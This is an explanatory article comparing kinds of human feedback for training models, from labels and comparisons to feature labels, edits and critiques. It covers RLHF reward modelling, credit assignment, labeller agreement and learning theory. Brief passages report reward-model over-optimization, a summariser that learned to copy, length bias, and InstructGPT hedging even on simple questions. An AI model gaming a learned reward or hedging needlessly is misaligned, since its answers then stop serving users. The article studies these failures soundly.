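# Feature Labels, Corrections and Explanations as Feedback for Machine Learning, Compared with Labels and Comparisons

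## Kinds of feedback and how a model learns from them

Many machine learning systems learn from people's judgements. Someone files an email under "spam", gives a film four stars or picks the better of two chatbot answers, and a program adjusts so that its later outputs fit such judgements better. The form in which the program receives a judgement is called a feedback channel. The most familiar channels, labels and comparisons, give a verdict without the reasons for it. People can also name the features that matter, mark the faulty part of a text, correct it, or write down what is wrong.

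Researchers took up these richer kinds of feedback in two separate periods. The first was in the 2000s and 2010s, in interactive machine learning, where a person sees a model's output, responds, and quickly sees the updated model. *Power to the People*, by Amershi, Cakmak and colleagues, traces the term in human–computer interaction to Crayons, a 2003 system for separating an image's foreground from its background. The user painted a few brushstrokes, looked at the result, and painted again wherever the program had gone wrong. The second period came with large language models, which write text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Their training with human feedback began with comparisons, and the richer kinds followed.

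### One flawed summary, seven channels

Suppose a language model summarises a news article about a city council that voted to close a bridge for repairs. Its four-sentence summary is clear and accurate, except that it says the vote took place "on 12 March", a date the model made up because the article doesn't give one.

A *label* assigns the summary to a class. If the classes are "acceptable" and "unacceptable", a strict reviewer picks "unacceptable", the same label they would give a summary that got everything wrong. A class such as "contains a factual error" is more specific, but someone has to define it beforehand, and it still doesn't identify which fact is wrong. A *rating* records how good the summary is. Three out of five distinguishes this summary from a hopeless one, though not from one that is accurate but badly written.

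A *comparison* is a judgement of which of two outputs is better, with no reason given, so the example needs a second summary. Summary A contains the invented date. Summary B doesn't, but it rambles and omits the cost of the repairs. A reviewer may well prefer A. The record then shows A as the better summary, but doesn't show whether the reviewer missed the error or noticed it and still preferred A. This is normal in comparison data. Lambert (2025) points out in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the chosen answer is often not correct, only better than the alternative.

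A *feature* is a property of an input or output that a learner can use, such as a word in an email or the politeness of a reply. A *feature label* is a person's statement that a feature matters, or that it indicates a particular class. Here it might be "dates that do not appear in the article count against a summary." This applies to every future summary as well as this one. It does not record whether this summary has the fault, or how serious the fault is compared with a missing cost figure.

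With a *marked span*, the reviewer highlights "on 12 March". This shows exactly where the problem is, but the date could be false, irrelevant or merely awkward, so some interfaces also ask for a category. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans*, CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues (2025) had annotators highlight passages they liked or disliked and tick reasons from a list, which had 20 for liking a passage and 19 for disliking it. A passage that a person highlights as the reason for a label is called a *rationale*.

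An *edit*, or *correction*, is a changed version of the output that the person thinks is better. If a reviewer corrects a summary by deleting a three-word date, aligning the two versions shows where the change was made but not why. From that one deletion, a learner cannot tell whether the reviewer found the date false or dislikes dates in summaries.

*Natural-language feedback* is free text about what is wrong or right with an output, or how to improve it, such as "The article gives no date for the vote, so take it out." Text that points out flaws in one output is a *critique*, whether a person or a model wrote it. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) notes that language can address behaviour at any granularity. The example above shows where the fault is, what it is and how to fix it, but not how serious it is, so it doesn't settle whether A is still better than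 B.

A more formal way to distinguish kinds of feedback is by the options the person chooses from. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) treats a rating as a choice of a number from an interval, a comparison as a choice between two outputs, and a correction as a choice among all the changes someone could make to the output. With more options, a person can give more specific feedback, but choosing usually takes more work.

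### How a classifier learns from labels

The simplest learners in this literature are text classifiers that count words. For example, a naive Bayes classifier might sort email into "résumés" and "news". It counts how often each word occurs in the emails that people have put in each class. To classify a new email, it multiplies together the frequencies of that email's words in each class, adjusts for how common the class is, and picks the class with the larger result. If "job" makes up four words in a thousand in résumé emails and one in a thousand in news emails, each occurrence of "job" multiplies the odds in favour of "résumés" by four.

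A new label changes the counts for every word in the email, relevant or not. When there are few labels, coincidences can have a large effect. If the first news emails happen to report employment figures, for example, "job" becomes evidence for "news". More labels eventually correct this, but a feature label can correct it directly. Amershi and colleagues describe an interface that showed the user this association in a bar graph and let them adjust it so that "job" counted towards "résumés" instead.

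The same thing happens with the bridge summary. A word-count classifier that receives it with the label "unacceptable" will treat "bridge" and "council" as evidence that later summaries are unacceptable, as much as "March", until it receives enough acceptable summaries about bridges and councils to correct the error.

### From comparisons to a trained language model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model to produce outputs that score highly on a *reward model*, a second model trained on people's judgements to score outputs. These judgements are usually comparisons. The language model can already follow instructions before RLHF starts.

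First, people can compare answers. The model writes two or more answers to the same prompt and a reviewer picks the best one, which most people find easier than writing a good answer themselves. Some interfaces also ask how much better it is. Lambert describes an early eight-point scale from the AI company Anthropic that ran from strongly preferring one answer to strongly preferring the other, but training used only which answer the reviewer preferred.

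Next, engineers fit the reward model. They take a language model and add a small output layer that turns its internal state at the end of a text into a single number, the reward r. The Bradley–Terry formula connects these numbers to the reviewers' choices:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

If the reward model gives summary A 1.2 and summary B 0.2, the difference is 1, exp(−1) is about 0.37, and the probability that A is preferred is 1/1.37, or about 0.73. The formula therefore predicts that A wins about 73 of 100 such judgements, counting the other 27 as noise. The probability depends only on the difference between the rewards, so rewards of 5.2 and 4.2 also give 0.73, and a reward of 1.2 does not by itself mean that a summary is good.

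Fitting adjusts the reward model until the choices people made become probable. For each comparison, the training program computes a loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the formula gave to the reviewer's choice. If the reviewer chose A, the loss is 0.31 and the adjustment widens the gap between the two rewards with a strength of 0.27. If the reviewer chose B, the loss is 1.31 and the adjustment narrows the gap with a strength of 0.73. A less probable choice therefore changes the reward model more. According to Lambert, OpenAI used 33,000 prompts at this stage for InstructGPT, whose methods were also used for ChatGPT.

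The last stage trains the language model itself. The language model writes an answer, the reward model scores it, and a reinforcement learning algorithm changes the language model's parameters so that high-scoring answers become more probable. The algorithm maximises the average reward minus a penalty, β × KL, where KL (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how far the model's probabilities have moved from those of the starting model and β sets the weight of the penalty. The penalty is there because the reward model only approximates what people want. Optimizing too much for its score leads to *over-optimization*, in which the score keeps rising after the true quality of the answers has stopped improving.

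Some later methods still use comparisons as feedback but train the language model directly on the pairs, without a separate reward model. The best known is direct preference optimization (DPO).

### Which words earned the score

The reward model returns one number for a whole text, and the learning algorithm has to turn that number into changes in the probability of individual tokens. Working out which tokens deserve the credit or the blame is the problem of *credit assignment*. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the basic form of the update:

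change in parameters ∝ (R − b) × [sum over all tokens of the gradient of log P(token | prompt and earlier tokens)]

R is the reward for the finished text and b is a baseline, for example the average reward for answers to that prompt. The gradient is the direction to move the parameters to make a token more probable. Because R − b is outside the sum, every token's gradient has the same multiplier.

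Suppose summary A scores 1.2 and the model's summaries of the article average 0.4. The multiplier is the difference, 0.8, so the update makes "bridge", "council" and "12 March" all more likely. The date is invented, but training reinforces it because the rest of the summary was good. *Each Reward to Its Relevant Tokens* (2026) gives a closely similar example from database queries, in which only the selected column was wrong but the training method credited the entire query.

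A model can still learn from a single score, but learning is slower and noisier. Over many samples, summaries with invented dates should score lower on average than those without, provided that the reward model is sensitive to the difference, and mistaken adjustments to other tokens tend to cancel out. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), the algorithm in much early RLHF, also trains another network to estimate, at each point in a text, what reward the finished text will get. A sharp drop in that estimate right after "12 March" would locate the fault. *S2T-RLHF* (2026) argues that these estimates are often too imperfect for this, and that the signals for different tokens are highly correlated and frequently share the same sign. Faults are also harder to locate in longer answers. According to the survey *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), a model's answer runs to about 500 tokens for a school-level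 mathematics problem and to 10,000–30,000 or more for hard competition problems.

A similar difficulty arises one stage earlier, in the comparison itself. *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training* (Wu, Hu and colleagues, 2023) observes that a preference between two long texts does not show which aspects of them influenced the person. If the person prefers A to B, the reason could be the cost figure, the tidier prose, or even the date, which makes the summary look precise. If a reward model learned from enough similar pairs to favour dates, it would teach the language model to invent more of them.

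A *span-level reward* is a score attached to a stretch of text instead of the whole output, and it is relevant to both difficulties. Wu and colleagues illustrate it with a two-sentence answer about boiling water. An ordinary reward model gives the whole answer a score of −0.35. A reward model that scores each sentence for factuality gives the false first sentence −0.5 and the true second sentence +0.5.

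### What one item tells, what it costs, and whether the learner can use it

Feedback channels differ mainly in how much information one item gives the learner, how much effort it takes to give, and whether the learner can use it. A channel can do well on one of these measures and badly on another, so a more detailed channel is not always better. *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (Metz, Lindner and colleagues, 2024) lists seven criteria, based on a survey of 141 papers.

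Metz and colleagues suggest that a statement about a feature may generalise more broadly than a judgement of a single action. They also say that a person may rate a whole episode of behaviour while reacting to one conspicuous part of it. The bridge summary, for example, lost two points because of three words, but its rating of three out of five covers four sentences.

More detailed feedback does not always take proportionally more time and mental effort. Annotators timed by CH-Wang and colleagues took 419 seconds per pair to read two long answers and pick one. Marking spans and ticking reasons as well brought the total to 455 seconds, 9 per cent more, probably because careful reading took most of the time. In the work of Wu and colleagues, marking the errors in one answer took about six minutes, as did comparing four answers to the same question. Writing an answer from scratch took about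 fifteen minutes in other researchers' work. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024) cites a finding that writing free-text feedback takes roughly three times as long as giving a preference.

The third measure is the easiest for interface designers to overlook. The Bradley–Terry loss accepts only a pair of texts and a winner, so someone has to devise a way to use a comment such as "the article gives no date for the vote" to update the model's parameters. For marked spans, CH-Wang and colleagues had the language model rewrite each disliked passage in turn and treated every before-and-after pair as a comparison. They concede that the intermediate versions may not all be improvements, in which case some pairs teach the model the wrong preference. In the September 2026 edition of his book, Lambert still lists token-level and natural-language feedback among the alternatives that researchers have pursued in less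 detail. He says they provide a richer signal but make data collection more complicated.

Usability also depends on the kind of learner, which makes the two periods of research hard to compare. A word-count classifier has a list of named features, each with a number that a person can change, and it can show the effect at once. Amershi and colleagues report that participants in the study with the adjustable bar graph still had trouble choosing which of thousands of words to adjust. A language model has billions of parameters, and a reviewer could not pick out one as the weight on invented dates. Its output is also open-ended text instead of one class from a short list. But it can read a sentence of criticism, which the classifier cannot. Results from one therefore do not automatically apply to the other. If labelling words saves effort with an email sorter, that is a reason to try something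 similar with a language model, but not evidence that it will work. Results may not carry over between language models either. CH-Wang and colleagues ran their experiments on a model with 8 billion parameters and say that nobody knows whether the method would improve the largest current ones.

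## Why language-model training began with comparisons

Comparisons came to language-model training from robotics and video games. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) used them to train simulated robots and agents that played Atari games. OpenAI researchers, including Paul Christiano, then applied them to text in three papers between 2019 and 2022, all of which he co-authored. By 2023, comparisons were so common that the abstract of *Direct Preference Optimization* described existing methods in general as collecting labels of the relative quality of outputs.

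### Two clips and four arrow keys

In the 2017 experiments, a person watched two clips of one to two seconds each and pressed an arrow key. Left or right chose the better clip, up meant a tie and down meant "can't tell". The training program discarded the "can't tell" answers and counted a tie as half a vote for each clip. Each answer took three to five seconds on average, and one task needed between 30 minutes and five hours of human time. A one-legged robot could do backflips after 900 answers, which took less than an hour to give.

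The contractors who gave most of this feedback first read instructions on what to look for. For the one-legged robot's ordinary task, the first priority was that its centre should move to the right, and height was the tiebreaker. These instructions describe features, but only the contractors received them, so the reward model had to infer them from several hundred key presses. On a task with a four-legged robot, Christiano and colleagues asked people to prefer clips in which it stood upright, and human feedback trained a better robot than error-free simulated feedback did. They attribute the gain to that instruction.

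### The test against scores

Christiano and colleagues asked for comparisons instead of scores because they found it much easier for people to give consistent comparisons, especially on the robot tasks. They report no measurement of this, and no agreement rate between contractors. They simply assumed, when fitting the reward model, that people answer at random 10 per cent of the time.

They did test how well a reward model learns from each format, using a simulated teacher. In one version, the teacher picked the clip with the higher true reward. In the other, it gave each clip's exact total reward, and the reward model learned to predict it by minimising squared error. On the robot tasks, with 700 simulated labels and five runs per task, comparisons worked much better. On the Atari games, with 5,500 labels and three runs, the two formats often gave quite different results, but neither was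 consistently better.

Comparisons did better than exact scores on the robot tasks even though scores contain more information, since two clips' scores can be used to work out which clip won but not the reverse. Christiano and colleagues think the likely cause is that the size of the rewards varied a lot. Suppose most clips earn 2 or 4 points and a few earn 400. Predicting 360 for one of the large ones adds 1,600 to the squared error, while mistaking a 2 for a 4 adds only 4, so the reward model mostly learns to get the large ones right. A comparison records only which clip won, however large the rewards are. The Atari results fit this explanation. The researchers had reduced those rewards to little more than plus or minus, and comparisons no longer had an advantage.

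This is weaker support for comparisons than it looks. The simulated teacher never made a mistake, so the experiment can't show whether comparisons made by people teach a model more than scores given by people. It also included only one method of learning from scores, and rescaling the scores first might have narrowed the gap.

### From clips to text

*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) applied the method to GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. Workers for the labelling company Scale AI read a passage and picked the happiest or the most vividly descriptive of four continuations. In other tasks they picked the best of four summaries. The researchers offered four options because a labeller who has already read a long article can judge extra summaries with little extra work. The reward model gave each option i a score rᵢ, and the predicted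 probability that a labeller would pick it was exp(rᵢ) divided by the sum of exp(rⱼ) over all four options. This extends the Bradley–Terry formula, which covers two options.

An earlier version of the project asked for ratings from 1 to 10. Ziegler and colleagues say that ratings provide more information per label in the best case, but that comparisons were "almost as useful" in experiments on synthetic tasks. The team gave up ratings because they were hard to manage. Two good labellers would use the scale differently, so someone had to normalise their scores. Scores bunched around values such as 7 and 8, which let simple answering strategies get past the quality checks. Scores also drifted during training, as labellers got used to what the improving model produced.

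Training on comparisons also created a quality problem, because the summariser became what the paper calls a "smart copier". It copied whole sentences from the source 71 per cent of the time on Reddit posts and 98 per cent of the time on news articles. Labellers preferred its summaries to human-written ones in 96 and 84 per cent of cases respectively. Their instructions told them to penalise inaccuracy but did not mention copying, and copied sentences are usually accurate. The researchers also suspected that some labellers were checking for copying as a quick test of accuracy. A learner could not tell from the choices alone whether labellers were rewarding accuracy or copying.

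A labeller choosing among four flawed summaries has to weigh one kind of flaw against another, and honest people do this differently. Ziegler and colleagues therefore suggested asking labellers to describe what is wrong with a summary or to correct it, but the field took years to act on this. Two people who disagree about the worst problem may still agree that each has pointed out a real one. So the first of these language-model papers already proposed richer feedback, and it did so to get more agreement between labellers, which was also why the team had moved from ratings to comparisons.

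### The same question, put to better-trained labellers

The next project kept using comparisons and tried to improve the labellers' work. For *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) hired labellers by the hour and gave them paid training, in which the researchers sometimes explained which summary they had chosen and why. They also answered questions in a shared chat room and dismissed the weakest performers. Before seeing a Reddit post, a labeller read each summary by itself and wrote down what it seemed to say, which exposed ambiguities that someone who knew the post would miss. The labeller then compared two summaries on a nine-point scale of confidence. The paper supports its choice of comparisons over ratings in a single footnote, which cites work by Li, Weston and Roller on evaluating dialogue systems.

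Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, used the method for InstructGPT and say that their methodology follows the two summarisation projects. To collect comparisons faster, they changed the format by having about 40 contractors rank between four and nine answers to each prompt. Ranking four answers gives 6 pairs and ranking nine gives 36, so 33,000 prompts would yield between 198,000 and about 1.2 million pairs. But these pairs overlap heavily. When the researchers shuffled them together as if they were independent, the reward model overfitted after a single pass, so they had to process all the pairs from one prompt together.

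In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Bai, Jones and colleagues at Anthropic retrained their models roughly every week on fresh feedback. *Constitutional AI* (2022), a follow-up from the same company, describes how crowdworkers compared two answers to a prompt and marked the more helpful one or, in a separate collection, the more harmless one. For the harmlessness data, the workers also wrote prompts meant to provoke harmful answers. Asking about the two qualities separately lets the learner use information about which quality each judgment concerns, which is a small step towards feature-level feedback.

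### How often people agreed

| Project | One judgement | Number collected | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano and colleagues | Better of two clips | 700 per robot task, 5,500 per Atari game | No rate reported |
| Ziegler and colleagues | Best of four texts | 5,000 for style, 60,000 for summaries | Two labellers: 38% on happy continuations, 46% on Reddit summaries. Two researchers: 62% and 61%. Chance: 25% |
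| Stiennon and colleagues | Better of two summaries | 64,832 | Two labellers: 72%. Labeller and researcher: 77%. Two researchers: 73%. Chance: 50% |
| Ouyang and colleagues | Ranking of four to nine answers | Rankings for 33,000 prompts | Two labellers: 73%. Two labellers from a separate group: 77% |

The 2019 percentages are much lower than the later ones partly because people are less likely to agree when choosing among four options than between two. The gap between labellers and researchers in that project is more informative, since both groups answered the same kind of question. (The paper's main text gives 38 and 46 per cent as the agreement between researchers and labellers. The table above follows its appendix, which breaks the figures down by who was answering.) By 2020 the gap had closed, and labellers agreed with researchers about as often as researchers agreed with each other.

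Careful recruitment did not raise the agreement rate of about 73 per cent. If every pair had a truly better summary, and labellers missed it independently and equally often, 72 per cent agreement would mean that each labeller was wrong about one time in six. More votes would then help, and taking the majority vote of three labellers did raise agreement with researchers from 72 to 77 per cent. Stiennon and colleagues nevertheless usually bought one label per pair, to cover more pairs.

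Some pairs may have no better summary, though. In one example from the paper, summary A makes a claim that the post doesn't support, while summary B is accurate but misses the point. Four workers chose A and three chose B. As with the two bridge summaries, more votes would only measure how many people care more about coverage than accuracy. Discussion had a larger effect than voting. The researchers agreed on roughly 65 to 80 per cent of comparisons, depending on difficulty, but on about 95 per cent of those they had discussed. Some of that increase may be deference to colleagues, but it suggests that much of the disagreement was about reasons, which people could share in conversation but the comparison data left out.

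### What labellers recorded besides the winner

Labellers in these projects did much more than pick the better output, and most of the extra information was not used to train the reward model. In the 2020 project, labellers answered on a nine-point scale, but the loss used only which summary they preferred. Their confidence levels helped to select clean validation data. Filtering the training data by confidence did not help, because training on hesitant judgements was better than leaving them out.

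Stiennon and colleagues also had people rate summaries from 1 to 7 for coverage, accuracy, coherence and overall quality, but they used these ratings to evaluate finished models. Labellers could write explanations on the labelling website too. They surprised the researchers by preferring the first three sentences of a news article to the human-written summary. The scores didn't show why, so the researchers read the explanations for 20 cases where the preference was strong. In 13 of them the human-written summary left out a key point, and in 10 it contained information that wasn't in the article.

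Edits were just as useful for diagnosis. The team asked labellers to improve summaries with minimal changes, then checked whether the reward model scored the edited version higher. The larger model did so 82.8 per cent of the time, close to the 84.1 per cent of the time that a separate group of people preferred the edit. But when the edit made a summary shorter, the model scored it higher only 62.6 per cent of the time, while people preferred it 76.4 per cent of the time. A small set of corrections thus revealed that the reward model had learned to favour longer summaries. The paper lists edits and explanations among the kinds of feedback that could be used for training in future work.

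For InstructGPT, labellers gave each answer an overall score from 1 to 7 and filled in eleven yes-or-no items, such as whether it made up facts or gave harmful advice. Ouyang and colleagues used these records to show that InstructGPT invented information about half as often as GPT-3 on tasks such as summarising a given text (21 against 41 per cent), but they trained the reward model only on labellers' rankings of the answers. Training did include one richer kind of feedback. Labellers wrote example answers for about 13,000 prompts, and the language model learned to imitate these before any comparisons were used.

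### How well the reasons held up

The argument that judging is easier than demonstrating is strongest where demonstration is impossible. For example, anyone can recognise a backflip by a one-legged robot, even though nobody can show the robot how to do one. People can write summaries, so for that task the question is whether a model learns more from an hour of labellers' writing or an hour of their comparisons. Stiennon and colleagues didn't test this because their comparisons took thousands of labeller hours, and they say that spending the same amount of time on collecting good written summaries would have been prohibitively expensive. Labellers preferred InstructGPT's answers to those of the model trained only on demonstrations 73 per cent of the time, but this doesn't settle the question either, because InstructGPT learned from demonstrations as well as comparisons.

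The claim that non-experts can provide the comparisons needs qualifying. The backflip feedback came from the researchers, and relying on many untrained labellers produced the smart copier. The remedy was to train and supervise labellers and dismiss some of them. Comparisons need no shared scale, so it doesn't matter if one labeller's 7 is another's 5, but labellers can still disagree about whether accuracy matters more than coverage.

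Generality is the reason that has held up best. Stiennon and colleagues point out that the method suits any task in which people can compare samples, from dialogue to translation to music. The data format and the loss stay the same across tasks, which is a large practical advantage for a company training one model for many tasks. *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (2019), a survey, also calls asking for preferences or rankings "more natural".

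Cost gave researchers another reason to stay with comparisons. In 2017, about 5,000 labels for an Atari game cost about $36 at the US minimum wage, and the computing cost about $25. Christiano and colleagues concluded that reducing the number of labels further would bring diminishing returns. The main benefit promised by richer feedback is getting more out of each item, so it could save little money at those prices. The potential savings were larger by 2020, when a single summarisation project used thousands of hours of labelling.

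The faults of comparisons can usefully be sorted into open problems and fundamental limitations, a distinction taken from the title of Casper, Davies and colleagues' *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023). Money and management can reduce the problems of careless workers and single votes. The format itself, however, leaves out the reason for a preference and its strength. An answer that loses because of a typo and one that loses because of dangerous medical advice are each recorded as one loss, although repeated comparisons can recover some of the difference.

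Without the reason for a preference, a reward model can learn to favour the wrong feature, as with the bridge summary's invented date. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* says that current approaches often learn correlations instead of the actual causes of people's feedback. Copying and length were two such correlates, and hedging may have been a third in InstructGPT. Its labellers had instructions to reward admissions of uncertainty, and the finished model hedged even on simple questions with clear answers. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that the reward model had learned to favour hedging itself. The instruction was about being honest when unsure, but the rankings seem not to have conveyed that condition.

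### Interactive learning in the reference lists

The early papers cited research on people teaching machines. The 2017 paper's bibliography includes TAMER, a system by Knox and Stone in which a person trains a program by rewarding its behaviour, and work on learning language through interactive games and on evolving pictures by letting users choose among them. Christiano and colleagues explain why they did not simply extend some of these systems. Two of them learned only while a trainer was giving feedback, which is impractical for a game that takes thousands of hours of practice. This objection concerns how often a person must respond, so it doesn't count against corrections or feature labels, and it would also apply to comparisons if no reward model stood in for the person.

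The 2019 and 2020 reference lists include a paper by Hancock and colleagues on a chatbot that learned from users telling it what it should have said. The 2020 list adds a paper on a system that learned to describe images from natural-language feedback. Ouyang and colleagues' review of earlier research mentions a method that uses written feedback to improve GPT-3's prompts. None of the 2017, 2019 and 2020 reference lists contains *Power to the People* or the experiments in which people labelled features for text classifiers, though this doesn't show that the researchers were unaware of the work.

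Feature labels would also have been hard to use for a technical reason. Some earlier systems that learned from preferences, including the one whose basic approach the 2017 paper follows, described behaviour with a short list of hand-written features. But the Atari reward model took in raw screen images, so, like a language model, it had no named features for a person to adjust.

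## What theory says each kind of feedback can teach

Early language-model projects chose comparisons because people could give them easily on almost any task. How much a learner can get from one comparison is a separate question that can be partly answered with mathematics.

### How many bits a comparison carries

Information theory measures the information in a message in bits. One bit is the amount of information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers were equally likely beforehand. A comparison has two possible results, so it carries at most one bit, and less if the learner could already guess the winner.

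Mistakes lower the figure. Suppose again that every pair has a truly better output and that annotators miss it independently. An error rate of 16 per cent would then produce the 73 per cent agreement seen in the summarisation and InstructGPT projects (0.84² + 0.16² ≈ 0.73). The information left in one comparison is

1 − [0.16 × log₂(1/0.16) + 0.84 × log₂(1/0.84)] = 1 − 0.634 ≈ 0.37 bit

On these assumptions, the 64,832 comparisons in the 2020 summarisation project contained at most about 23,700 bits (3 kilobytes) of information about which summaries were better.

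Other kinds of feedback can carry more information. An 80-word summary contains 3,240 stretches of consecutive words, so highlighting one can carry up to 11.7 bits. Ranking nine answers can carry up to 18.5 bits. Many of the pairs in such a ranking follow from others (if A beats B and B beats C, then A beats C), which helps explain why the InstructGPT team had trouble with overfitting.

The useful way to compare channels is by how many wrong ideas about the task a message lets a particular learner rule out. Counting bits doesn't show this, because a long message can contain little information about the task. Xu, Nie and colleagues (2025), in *Formalizing Learning from Language Feedback with Provable Guarantees*, give the example of a coin whose chance of landing heads is 0, 0.1 or 0.5. The learner bets on heads and hears either "match" or "miss". "Match" rules out a chance of 0, while "miss"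 rules out nothing, because the coin could land tails in all three cases. If the reply added that the coin seems tail-heavy, the learner could also rule out 0.5, but only if it understood the sentence.

Counting bits also leaves out the annotator's time and the learner's computing time. A set of labels can contain all the information a learner needs and still be useless because no known method extracts it fast enough. The research on feature feedback described below includes an example.

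### What a reward model can recover from comparisons

People usually compare answers to the same prompt, and even unlimited comparisons of this kind can't establish how rewards for different prompts compare. The Bradley–Terry formula depends only on differences between rewards, so adding the same amount to every reward for one prompt doesn't change the predictions for these comparisons. A summary of the bridge story with a reward of 3 is therefore not necessarily better than a summary of a football report with a reward of 2.

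The formula also assumes that one score per output can explain everybody's choices. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) show in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* that this is true exactly when the odds of each choice equal the ratio of two positive numbers, one for each output. So if people prefer summary A to B by 2 to 1, and B to C by 3 to 1, they must prefer A to C by 6 to 1, or 86 per cent of the time. But reviewers might judge the first pair on accuracy and the second on coverage, then split evenly between A and C, and no set of scores can reproduce those choices.

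When no scores can fit the choice probabilities, training finds the closest approximation the formula allows, giving more weight to pairs that appear often in the data. Pukdee and colleagues simulated this case by altering the choice probabilities. After 131,072 comparisons, the model's predicted probabilities were still wrong by 6.6 percentage points on average, compared with 2.8 points when scores could fit the choices.

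A reward model that fits the comparisons well can also be ambiguous. If A wins 73 per cent of the time, the reward gap is 1 whether every reviewer is unsure or 73 per cent firmly prefer A and the rest firmly prefer B.

The formula suits data in which the winning and losing outputs are drawn independently, for example from a generator of good answers and a generator of bad ones. The learned score is then the logarithm of how many times more often an output appears among the winners than among the losers. Edits are not independent draws, because the winner is an altered copy of the loser. Pukdee and colleagues warn that the formula may suit such pairs badly, which is a reason to be cautious about any method that converts corrections into ordinary comparisons.

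The number of comparisons a learner needs depends on margin and connectivity. The margin is the gap between two outputs' true scores. With a wider margin, the learner can make larger estimation errors and still rank the two outputs correctly. Connectivity measures how well the compared pairs link the outputs that matter at test time. If no comparison or chain of comparisons links a safety answer to a cookery answer, the data can't place them on one scale.

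Pukdee and colleagues checked this by training a simple reward model on 10,000 pairs from each of four real datasets. They tested all four models on UltraFeedback, a collection of general instruction-following answers. The model trained on UltraFeedback itself got 82 per cent of test pairs right. The one trained on SHP, which had the best connectivity to the test set but the smallest margins, got 78 per cent. HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF, which contain many safety comparisons, had larger margins than SHP but much lower connectivity, and the models trained on them got 74 and 75 per cent. Four datasets are too few to establish a general rule, and of the last two, the one with lower connectivity did slightly better. Still, the result suggests that how useful a comparison is depends heavily on which outputs someone chose to compare.

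### Choosing the best of several outputs

Many projects now generate N answers, have a person or a model pick the best, and pair it with one of the others. With N = 2, this is an ordinary comparison. *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) examines what a larger N changes, assuming a judge who always picks the truly best answer.

The mathematics is simplest when the rejected answer is a fresh random draw. Let F be the share of the model's possible answers that an answer matches or beats. When no single answer is very common, the learned reward is approximately

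r = (N − 1) × log F + a constant for the prompt

If one summary beats 80 per cent of the alternatives and another beats 40 per cent, their rewards differ by log 2, or 0.69, when N = 2, and the reward model predicts that the better one will win 67 per cent of the time. When N = 5, the difference is 2.77 and the predicted figure is 94 per cent, even though the summaries and the judge's opinion of them are the same. The rewards preserve the order of the answers, but the distances between them depend on N and on the alternatives. A dangerous error and a dull sentence could produce the same distance if equally many answers lay in between.

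In practice, the rejected answer is either a random one or the worst one from the same batch as the winner. The better answer then always wins, so training can keep lowering its loss by widening the reward gaps without limit. If the rewards are capped, the result gets closer to the simple case as N grows.

A larger N widens margins but lowers connectivity, because winners cluster near the top, which leaves few comparisons between middling answers. Pukdee and colleagues therefore recommend a large N when judgements are scarce and a smaller one when generating answers is the bottleneck.

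### When the person returns a better version

In a comparison, the system supplies both outputs. Shivaswamy and Joachims (2012), in *Online Structured Prediction via Coactive Learning*, studied what happens when the user supplies one of them. The system presents an output y for a situation x and receives no score, only a version ȳ from the user that is somewhat better, though usually not the best possible.

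Their learner describes each output by a list of feature values φ(x, y) and gives each feature a weight. It always presents the output with the highest weighted total, then updates its weights w by a simple rule:

new w = old w + φ(x, ȳ) − φ(x, y)

Suppose a summary's features include its number of dates and its number of invented dates. When a reviewer deletes the invented date "on 12 March" from the bridge summary, both counts fall by one, so both weights fall by one. If a reviewer later adds a correct date to another summary, the weight for dates goes back up while the weight for invented dates stays at −1. Together, the two edits distinguish a dislike of invented dates from a dislike of all dates, which the first edit could not do alone.

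Shivaswamy and Joachims measure failure by average regret, the mean difference in true value between the best possible output and the one the system presented. They assume that each edit gains at least a fraction α of the available improvement. If the best summary is worth 10 points more than the one on screen and the edit gains 2, α is 0.2. A quantity ξ records how far a particular edit falls short of this standard, which includes edits that make things worse. After T rounds,

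average regret ≤ (ξ₁ + … + ξ_T) / (αT) + 2R‖w\*‖ / (α√T)

Here R is the greatest length of a feature list, treated as a vector, and ‖w\*‖ is the length of the vector of true weights. The second term accounts for the loss while the system learns, and it halves whenever the number of rounds quadruples. The first term accounts for the loss from bad edits and may not shrink at all. With α at 0.2, an average shortfall of 0.1 adds 0.5 to the limit for as long as it continues. So small improvements are enough for learning, as long as users make them consistently.

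No algorithm can beat the 1/√T rate in general. The proof uses a sequence in which every round involves a new feature. Even a perfect correction then doesn't help in the next round, because corrections generalize only between situations that share features.

The researchers tested whether real users supply such improvements, using records of 16 students who answered ten questions with Google. They moved every result a student had clicked to the top of the list and had human assessors judge relevance. The new ranking was better for about 60 per cent of queries and worse for about 10 per cent, and most of the rest had not changed. This also held for students whose results the researchers had deliberately scrambled. These findings support the assumption for web search, where clicking takes almost no effort. Rewriting a paragraph is harder, and people may do it less reliably.

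The guarantee also requires that the feature list contain everything the user cares about. If the learner had no feature for invented dates, a user who deleted one could only teach it about dates in general. *Coactive Critiquing* (2016) lets users add critiques, which supply the missing features.

### When a person names the feature

Poulis and Dasgupta (2017), in *Learning with feature feedback*, analyse a document classifier in which each document is a mixture of topics. Some topics indicate a label, as legislation indicates "politics", and the learner must find out which topics do. With labels alone, even finding an assignment of labels to topics that is consistent with the data is NP-hard, so no known method solves every case in a reasonable time.

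The difficulty disappears when annotators also highlight a telling word, such as "filibuster". The program credits the topics connected with that word and counts how often each topic goes with each label. If the useful topics are equally common, the number of documents needed grows roughly as

(number of useful topics) × ln(number of topics × number of labels)

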